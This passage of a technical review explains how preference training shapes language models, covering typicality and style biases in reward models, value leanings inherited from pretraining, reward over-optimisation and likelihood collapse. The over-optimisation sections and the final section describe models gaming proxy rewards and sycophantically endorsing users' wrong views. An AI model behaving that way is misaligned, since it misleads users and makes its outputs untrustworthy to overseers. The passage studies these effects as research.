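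Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, more complete or more to the point, and a clear answer may well be easier to predict. Some of α could therefore reflect differences in quality that the correctness rating missed.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often base models give the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability. Across five base models and four preference datasets, this happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence for the bias because the comparison doesn't control for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets. The rates were lowest (51.6% to 56.4%) for a set of summaries that people had labelled.

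### What a familiarity bonus does to the formula

Suppose the reward is an answer's true usefulness u(y) plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y).

Putting this into q*(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log p(y)).

The last factor is just p(y) raised to the power α/β, so it merges with the first:

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Training on such a reward counts the reference probabilities more than once. Equally useful answers then no longer keep their reference proportions, and the likelier ones become more probable at the expense of the others. The table shows this for three equally useful answers with invented reference probabilities.

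| Answer | No bonus | α = β (power 2) | α = 2β (power 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

For power 2, the squares 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 sum to 0.46, and dividing each by that sum gives the third column. Power 2 has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. As α grows or β shrinks, nearly all the probability goes to the answer that was already most likely under the reference model.

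The bonus also makes it harder for a better but less common answer to win. To catch up with an answer that is ten times more likely, it now needs to be more useful by 2.3(α + β) in true usefulness instead of 2.3β, which is twice as much when α equals β.

The two powers of p merge only if the reference model is also the model whose probabilities track the raters' sense of familiarity. Zhang and colleagues use the base model for both. Most pipelines start preference training from an SFT model, and in that case the formula has two separate factors, one from each model.

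### From the regression to the formula

The fitted α of 0.57 cannot go straight into the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer. Using it anyway with a common β of 0.1 would wrongly give a power of 6.7 and answer A 99% of the probability.

A weight on the average is easy to convert to a weight on the total when answers have the same length. If both answers have 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. At a β of 0.1, the power is only about 1.03, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.97. The probabilities of the three tied answers barely change. At a β of 0.01, the power is about 1.29, and A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.66. The conversion also assumes that the reward model's scores are on the same scale as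 the regression.

When lengths differ, there is no single conversion. For example, a 50-token answer might have an average log-probability of −1.0 and a 200-token answer an average of −0.8. The regression gives the bonus to the longer answer because its average is higher. A bonus based on total log-probability would go to the shorter answer, which is far more likely overall (−50 against −160).

The regression is therefore good evidence that α is positive, with the caveat about unmeasured quality, but it does not show how much variety the bias removes. *Verbalized Sampling* describes typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse, and that goes further than this calculation supports. (The paper's title refers to its remedy, which is to prompt a model for several answers with their probabilities.)

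Exact ties may also be rare in practice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when people rate answers to an open-ended question as about equally good, reward models still tend to give those answers substantially different scores. Any such difference breaks the tie, so a model trained with a small β could lose variety even if raters had no typicality bias.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for a similar bias in the language models themselves. If preference data teach models to value predictable text, a model acting as a judge should favour such text more strongly after preference training. They followed two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. At every stage, the model judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. They measured how much the probability of picking a story as "better"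 varied with its predictability, holding length constant.

The OLMo-2 base model slightly favored predictable stories before any preference training, and DPO hardly changed this preference. Zephyr's estimates pointed slightly the other way at every stage, but the intervals included zero. For an average pair, the data rule out an increase of more than about 2.7 percentage points in the chance of picking the more predictable story. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

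The models' stories did become more predictable to an outside model, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr. But nearly all of that change came with SFT, before the models had trained on any comparisons. This counts against an account that puts most of the blame on preference data. However, the study used only ten story prompts, and the verdict a model gives when asked is different from the implicit reward it acquires through DPO. A typicality bias could exist in the implicit reward without showing up in the verdicts.

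### Length, lists and jargon

Surface features other than familiarity can also affect a reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of about 100 questions, adding more of the feature and changing as little else as possible. Rewriting can change an answer's quality, so they compared the result with a second rewrite that took the feature out again, instead of with the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote served as the human preference.

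The team then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a popular public collection of comparisons from the developer Skywork. The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time and the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time. People also strongly favoured the lists in these pairs, so the higher figure for lists does not mean a larger departure from human preferences. The reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed 39.4% of the time.

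Some of this can be traced to the training data. The team examined a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, the answer with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A small imbalance like the one for jargon seems to have become a much stronger tendency in the reward models. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but this understates the problem, because the reward models on average favoured features that people mildly disliked.

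To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user, which the models had not been overrating. All the questions were single English prompts, and rewritten answers may not exaggerate a feature the way real answers do.

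Developers can also overcorrect for length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect solution, a short correct one and a long correct one. An older model gave higher scores to long solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data to remove this bias, gave higher scores to short solutions, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. All five also scored an answer lower when it expressed uncertainty, even if the answer was wrong.

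These biases can move a model towards text that is more likely under pretraining or text that is less likely. A reward for familiar wording reinforces the reference model, but a reward for length works against it, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Jargon is probably less predictable than plain wording in most contexts, so a reward for jargon would also work against the reference model.

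### Scoring every one-word answer

There are too many possible answers to a question for a reward model to score them all, unless answers are limited to one token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question that calls for one word. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The method is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, and the result does not depend on which answers a language model happens to sample.

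They applied it to ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Six are based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2, with sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The Llama vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma vocabulary about 256,000.

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but their rankings were quite different. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety training data, in which case the low scores would come from the preference comparisons rather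 than from pretraining.

Ten models from a handful of developers are too few to isolate the effect of the starting model. In a regression that included the starting model, the developer, the number of parameters and the model's position on RewardBench, RewardBench position explained most of the similarity between rankings. The starting model's contribution was only marginally significant.

In the same search, common words also tended to get higher scores. The researchers related each word's score to the logarithm of its frequency in English, then repeated the analysis controlling for how positive or negative the word is. The table gives the number of reward models in which frequency had a significant positive effect.

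| Question | Frequency alone | With control for sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words are more common in English, which seems to account for much of the effect in the first two rows. The last row is more convincing, because a surplus of positive words cannot explain why common words score well as answers about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that the starting model's knowledge of word frequencies carries over into the reward. But a typicality bias among raters would produce the same pattern, and these data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

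### Freedom, love and the starting model

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), focused on the difference between "love" and "freedom". It used two categories, agency and communion, for which psychologists had already compiled and validated word lists. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

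The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

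The split is relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave a less clear result. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect one model family's tendency to score certain words highly regardless of the question.

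To see whether the difference came from the language models themselves, the researchers compared the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, again as answers to the 54 questions. The same split, including the reversal on negative questions, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. This is the most direct evidence that the difference predates the preference data. The study doesn't identify what caused the difference, because the two model families differ in their pretraining text and in many other ways.

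### Implicit rewards between two families

Another comparison uses the implicit reward, the reward that would turn one model into another. Developers normally compute it for a model and the version trained from it, but the formula works for any two models that assign probabilities to the same answers, so Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log-ratio of probabilities is a poor guide here, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

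score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Suppose a junk token goes from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. Its raw log-ratio is 6.9, but its weighted score is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 has a raw log-ratio of just 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted score put those ten words at the top.

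The team compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Of the about 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

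The search adds to the log-probability result by covering the whole shared vocabulary, instead of a list that the researchers chose, and by showing that the difference extends to much larger models. It is not independent confirmation, because the score rearranges the same probabilities.

If a reward model comes from the same family as the language model it trains and inherits the same leaning, that leaning counts twice. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a language model is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and that the reward model scores "love" 0.2 higher only because of its own pretraining. At a β of 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model is about 22 times as likely to answer "love". Remedies that reduce the reference model's influence, such as the one from Xiao and colleagues, would not remove the bias that comes from the reward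 model.

### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in their data and training methods as well as their starting models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and comparisons for both. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The team saved each model every 1,000 training steps and used each saved version to score every token in its vocabulary.

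In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families" and "marriages". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training with a gap remaining, and more passes over the same comparisons would probably not have closed it.

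More data helped reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the choice between the two collections made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap. Skywork's collection, which many leading open reward models use, is smaller than that.

Training on 100,000 comparisons does not always close the gap between reward models built on different pretrained models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, from Alibaba's model family, favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it persisted with more than 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate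 text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

The controlled runs are good evidence that the starting model causes some of the difference in rewards, since nothing else varied between them. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in practice, because they covered only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and may limit how much training can change the model. The same split exists in public reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, so small size alone does not explain it, but the amount of data needed to overcome it could be quite different for a large model.

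One-word answers have a similar limitation, because users rarely ask for the greatest thing ever in one word and reward models learn mostly from much longer answers. One-word answers do reveal differences that are hard to see in longer text, where accuracy, tone and completeness all affect the score. But a difference between the scores for "love" and "freedom" may have little effect on the score of a page of tax advice. The 2025 token search also used an optimisation method to look for high-scoring answers of a few tokens, up to nine in one case, and found similar patterns, but these answers are still much shorter than a normal reply.

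### Evidence from whole answers

Two studies looked for a link between pretraining and reward in answers of ordinary length, and both found a weak one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) took 977 chat prompts with answers from eight language models and had many reward models rank the answers. Because the answers differed in quality, the useful comparison is between reward models that ranked the same answers. Those built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher than the other reward models did.

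Fein and colleagues directly measured the link between reward and likelihood. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and computed how likely each one was under ten language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, adjusting for length. For each model, they then subtracted the median likelihood under the other nine. The difference measures how much an answer resembles that model's style, rather than how predictable it is in general. They correlated that difference with the scores from five reward models.

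The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations with magnitudes of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. These correspond to about 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Some correlations were negative, so resembling certain models lowers an answer's reward. The results do not conflict with the HelpSteer regression, because subtracting the median removes the general familiarity that the regression measures. They suggest that inherited style is a fairly small part of what determines the reward for a full-length answer.

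### The starting model's effect after preference training

An inherited bias in the reward matters most if it survives in the language model that users talk to. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested such models over the course of preference training, using a task from research on politeness. In each scenario, someone who has made something, such as a cake or a poem, asks a speaker for an opinion. The model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

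From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind and to appearing to balance the two in a particular way. When people call a one-star cake "not amazing", their choice reflects all three. The phrase conveys that the cake is bad, but less harshly than saying so directly.

They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, much like the early narrowing in the reward models. Training on UltraFeedback, whose machine-made labels emphasise truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on being informative. Training on Anthropic's human-labelled data, which emphasise harmlessness as well as helpfulness, raised the weight on being kind.

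The starting model generally mattered more. With either dataset and either method, the Qwen versions gave more weight to being informative than the Llama versions did, and the two families' overall profiles did not converge. A partial exception was the balance between informativeness and kindness that a speaker wants to project. All four versions ended up near the same value for this balance with PPO, while the two families stayed apart with DPO.

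This parallels the reward model results, but it does not show that the difference came through the reward. Under the KL-penalty formula, a trained model should keep some of its starting model's leanings even if the reward is neutral about them, and these runs lasted only one pass over the data. The PPO runs come closest to separating the starting model's influence from the reward's, since they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. But ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models in the token search, so some of what the Qwen versions learned from it may have come from Llama's pretraining.

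## Training experiments that vary the weight of reward against likelihood

Researchers can find out how much each signal contributes by changing its weight and training the model again. OpenAI did this while building InstructGPT, whose final objective has three parts:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ SFT model) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on an objective with three parts. The first is the reward, and the second is a penalty, weighted by β = 0.02, for drifting from the supervised fine-tuned model. Both are computed on answers the model writes to training prompts. The third, weighted by γ = 27.8, is the ordinary next-token objective, applied to random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight passages for every answer. The two weights cannot be compared directly because the quantities they multiply are on different scales.

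### What the pretraining term restored

The table compares 175-billion-parameter models trained with and without the third part. Each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reward and KL penalty | Pretraining term added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
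| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered less of the lost performance when the prompts had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained without the pretraining term scored 13.1, and the model trained with it scored 15.2. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone scored 15.8, so most of the drop from GPT-3 probably came from SFT rather than from the reward.

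Increasing the KL penalty did not replace the pretraining term. The team removed that term from a 1.3-billion-parameter model's training and raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The reference model in these runs was GPT-3 itself, so the failure was not due to holding the model close to an SFT model that had already lost some ability. A more likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, so it puts little constraint on how the model handles other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers directly.

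However, the pretraining term lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of the questions. Training with reward and a KL penalty raised this to 75%, and adding the pretraining term lowered it to 69%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models the figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so the pretraining term undid most of the improvement. Web text contains the misconceptions as well as the skills, and giving its likelihood more weight seems to bring back some of both.

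### Reward over-optimisation

Training a language model hard against a reward model's scores also favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure gets worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human judges, because the experiments would have needed an enormous number of human judgements. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project served as the "gold" model, whose scores were defined as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

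Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d).

The best-of-N curve rises almost linearly in d at first, then bends down. It peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). With invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. Halving b doubles the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-N formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 draws, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

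Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the same proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

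Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with higher proxy scores would then still raise the gold reward, on average by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern, such as being especially large among the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

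In reinforcement learning runs with different weights (β) on an explicit KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward. These results suggest that β affects how far the model moves but not the highest gold reward it can reach. However, Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

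### Follow-ups with DPO and larger reward models

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length bias changed the results but did not eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

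Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the gain is at most

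σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two quantities, the limit is σ√(2K), the same square-root growth that the exact formula implies near the starting model. When the data term is smaller, moving further away cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The sensible K therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

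Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the best gain fitted a straight line in √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), while lines in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was statistically clear only with the larger proxies. The evidence is therefore much stronger for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

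The pattern also held when a third of the labels were wrong according to the gold model. Aouad and colleagues' results support the square-root rise and suggest that data also plays a role. But they only selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed language model, so they did not test how the gold reward declines during reinforcement learning.

### Putting preferences into pretraining

The InstructGPT experiments mixed pretraining text into preference training. Korbak's thesis reports the reverse experiment, which adds feedback during pretraining. The model learns to predict web text given that text's preference score, so users can later ask it for text with a high score.

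By Bayes' rule, a model that learned this perfectly would give each text the probability

P(text | good score) = P(text) × P(good score | text) / P(good score).

Suppose one continuation has a probability of 0.02 and a 10% chance of a good score, while another has a probability of 0.01 and an 80% chance. Asking for a good score makes the second continuation four times as likely as the first, although it was half as likely before. This multiplies likelihood by a measure of quality, as the formula for preference training does, but this objective has no reference model or β. The model can still learn language and facts from low-scoring text without producing such text by default.

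Korbak found that using feedback from the start of training tends to work better than saving it for fine-tuning, which suggests that preventing unwanted behavior is easier than removing it later. Because nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, an automatic scorer has to rate the text, and its errors become part of pretraining.

### Damage that ranking accuracy hides

Preference training can also harm a model without affecting how well it ranks answers. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely and the rejected answer e⁴⁰ times less likely. The difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × 30 = 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. The loss is small, yet the model has become far less likely to write the chosen answer. The lost probability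 has gone to other texts, which labellers may never have judged.

Razin and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement. They predicted which datasets are at risk by measuring how similarly the model internally represents the chosen and rejected answers, as Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ECHO*. Li and colleagues regard some displacement as a routine effect of preference training but found that it can end in complete collapse.

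In the main experiment, the base model Llama-2-7B was trained to rank lists of four responses to driving situations. On unseen lists, the trained model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote text, nearly every sample just repeated the meaningless token "textt".

The runs collapsed because training had added nearly the same vector to the model's hidden state at every position, for chosen and rejected responses alike. The hidden state is the vector from which a language model computes its logits. In four collapsing runs, this common offset lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The loss depends on the gap, so it did little to stop the offset from growing. The offset also raised some tokens' logits more than others, and eventually one token's logit exceeded those of the tokens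 the base model would have chosen.

Adding the offset to the original base model reproduced the collapse, but adding random vectors of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the collapsed model's logits reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to zero on 60 prompts. These results are strong evidence that the offset caused the collapse. Fourteen of the 17 base models tested also collapsed when trained with this loss.

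The results depended heavily on the choice of loss. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained on pairs from UltraFeedback with three losses, each at its usual settings. One of them, SimPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The last column shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

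| Loss | Gap per token at which training pressure fades | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |

SimPO's low rate of degenerate samples is misleading because its answers had turned into strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition misses. With three times as much training and all weights free to change, 80% of its samples were degenerate. DPO remained stable with three times the training.

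DPO avoided this collapse because of the size of its β. Its reference model does not explain the difference, since adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. DPO applies β to the log-probability of the whole answer, which averaged 182 tokens here, so its β of 0.1 is equivalent to about 18 on the per-token average. That is roughly 150 times the 0.12 in the loss that collapsed. The per-token loss therefore gave likelihood far less weight than preference training normally does.

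The most dramatic results therefore come from unusual settings, and most of these runs also started from base models instead of SFT models. Li and colleagues ran SimPO from a public SFT model with its developers' settings and saw no collapse, but longer training led to the familiar kind of over-optimisation. Two reward models scored the trained model's answers higher than the SFT model's 63% to 65% of the time after the normal amount of training, and only 33% to 34% of the time after three times as much.

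Across 17 Llama-2 runs, the better a model ranked unseen preference pairs, the less often the two reward models preferred its answers (rank correlation about −0.8). The runs used different losses, so the correlation does not show that better ranking always makes text worse. Both reward models more often preferred answers from the runs that kept more probability on the base model's ten most likely tokens.

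Directly raising the likelihood of the chosen answers, which is similar to InstructGPT's pretraining term, is a partial remedy. Li and colleagues found that it brought the per-token loss close to DPO in the judges' comparisons. In a longer run on the driving data, however, most of the probability that training moved still went to one rare token, even though only 2% of samples were degenerate. Hiding the offset from the loss and also penalising its growth prevented this in all four base models they tried.

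### Training without a KL penalty

Most RLHF implementations still included a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Developers can leave it out, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs. The penalty's effect depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence.

Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. If p and q are the reference and trained models' probabilities for a token, two common estimates are log(q/p) and p/q − 1 − log(p/q). Both give the right value on average, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that such estimates can still have the wrong gradient, which is what training follows.

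If developers add the first estimate directly to the loss, its gradient averages out to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference model. The GRPO algorithm adds the second estimate to the loss. Its gradient weights each sampled token by p/q, which on average gives the token-level gradient of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. Only subtracting the first estimate from the reward gives the intended gradient on average.

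Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, testing each of the two estimates in the loss and in the reward. Training was unstable at several values of β with the first estimate in the loss, and it collapsed with the second estimate in the reward. GRPO's combination, the second estimate in the loss, was stable. But the first estimate in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

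Without a penalty, the main restraint seems to be that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Those answers already had a reasonable probability, so each update stays fairly close to what the model was doing. SFT, by contrast, can pull a model towards text it would almost never have written.

Lambert's book describes several experiments that support this explanation. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow a route using directions such as "north" and then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that models forgot more about old tasks the further they moved from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task (R² of 0.96). Models trained on-policy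 forgot less because, among the many ways to solve the new task, they tended to find one near the starting point. When the researchers tested the possible causes separately, training on the model's own answers explained the whole advantage over SFT, and lowering the probability of bad answers made no noticeable difference.

However, on-policy training only slows the drift. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet the model's benchmark scores fell. Gao and colleagues' models were also trained on-policy, and their gold reward still peaked and then fell. The type of reward probably matters here. With a verifiable reward, once all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, they earn the same score, and an algorithm that compares each answer with the group's average makes no further change. A reward model nearly always scores some answers above others, so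 training keeps changing the model. This would make it safer to drop the KL penalty when training for mathematics than for style.

The KL penalty may also be more useful when training is less strictly on-policy, as in systems that save time by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can help keep such training stable.

### What a synthetic "true" reward can establish

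Unlike human raters, a gold reward model gives researchers an exact and consistent score for any number of answers. Gao and colleagues could therefore use labels with no noise, and the gold reward still fell. This shows that an imperfect proxy is enough to cause over-optimisation, even without careless raters.

The exact position of the peak is much less likely to carry over to real training. A gold model is a reward model with inherited biases, and as optimisation continues, the answers it scores look less and less like those its labellers compared. A fall in its score may therefore not mean that people would rate the answers lower. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so any mistake they shared counted as true reward. Real over-optimisation could be worse than the curves suggest. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing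 a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies.

Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the first score stopped carrying over to the second. This test can detect errors specific to one half of the data, but not tastes that all the raters shared and later users would dislike.

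Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rate answers from models trained with different values of β. Ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. People therefore also preferred an intermediate weight on the reward, though the best value applies only to that reward model and length of training.

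## Agreement with users: a prediction tested by selection experiments

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. Researchers have studied sycophancy in preference data, in theory and in experiments, so it is a good test of whether the formula for the ideal trained model can predict a change in behaviour.

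### What raters and reward models favour

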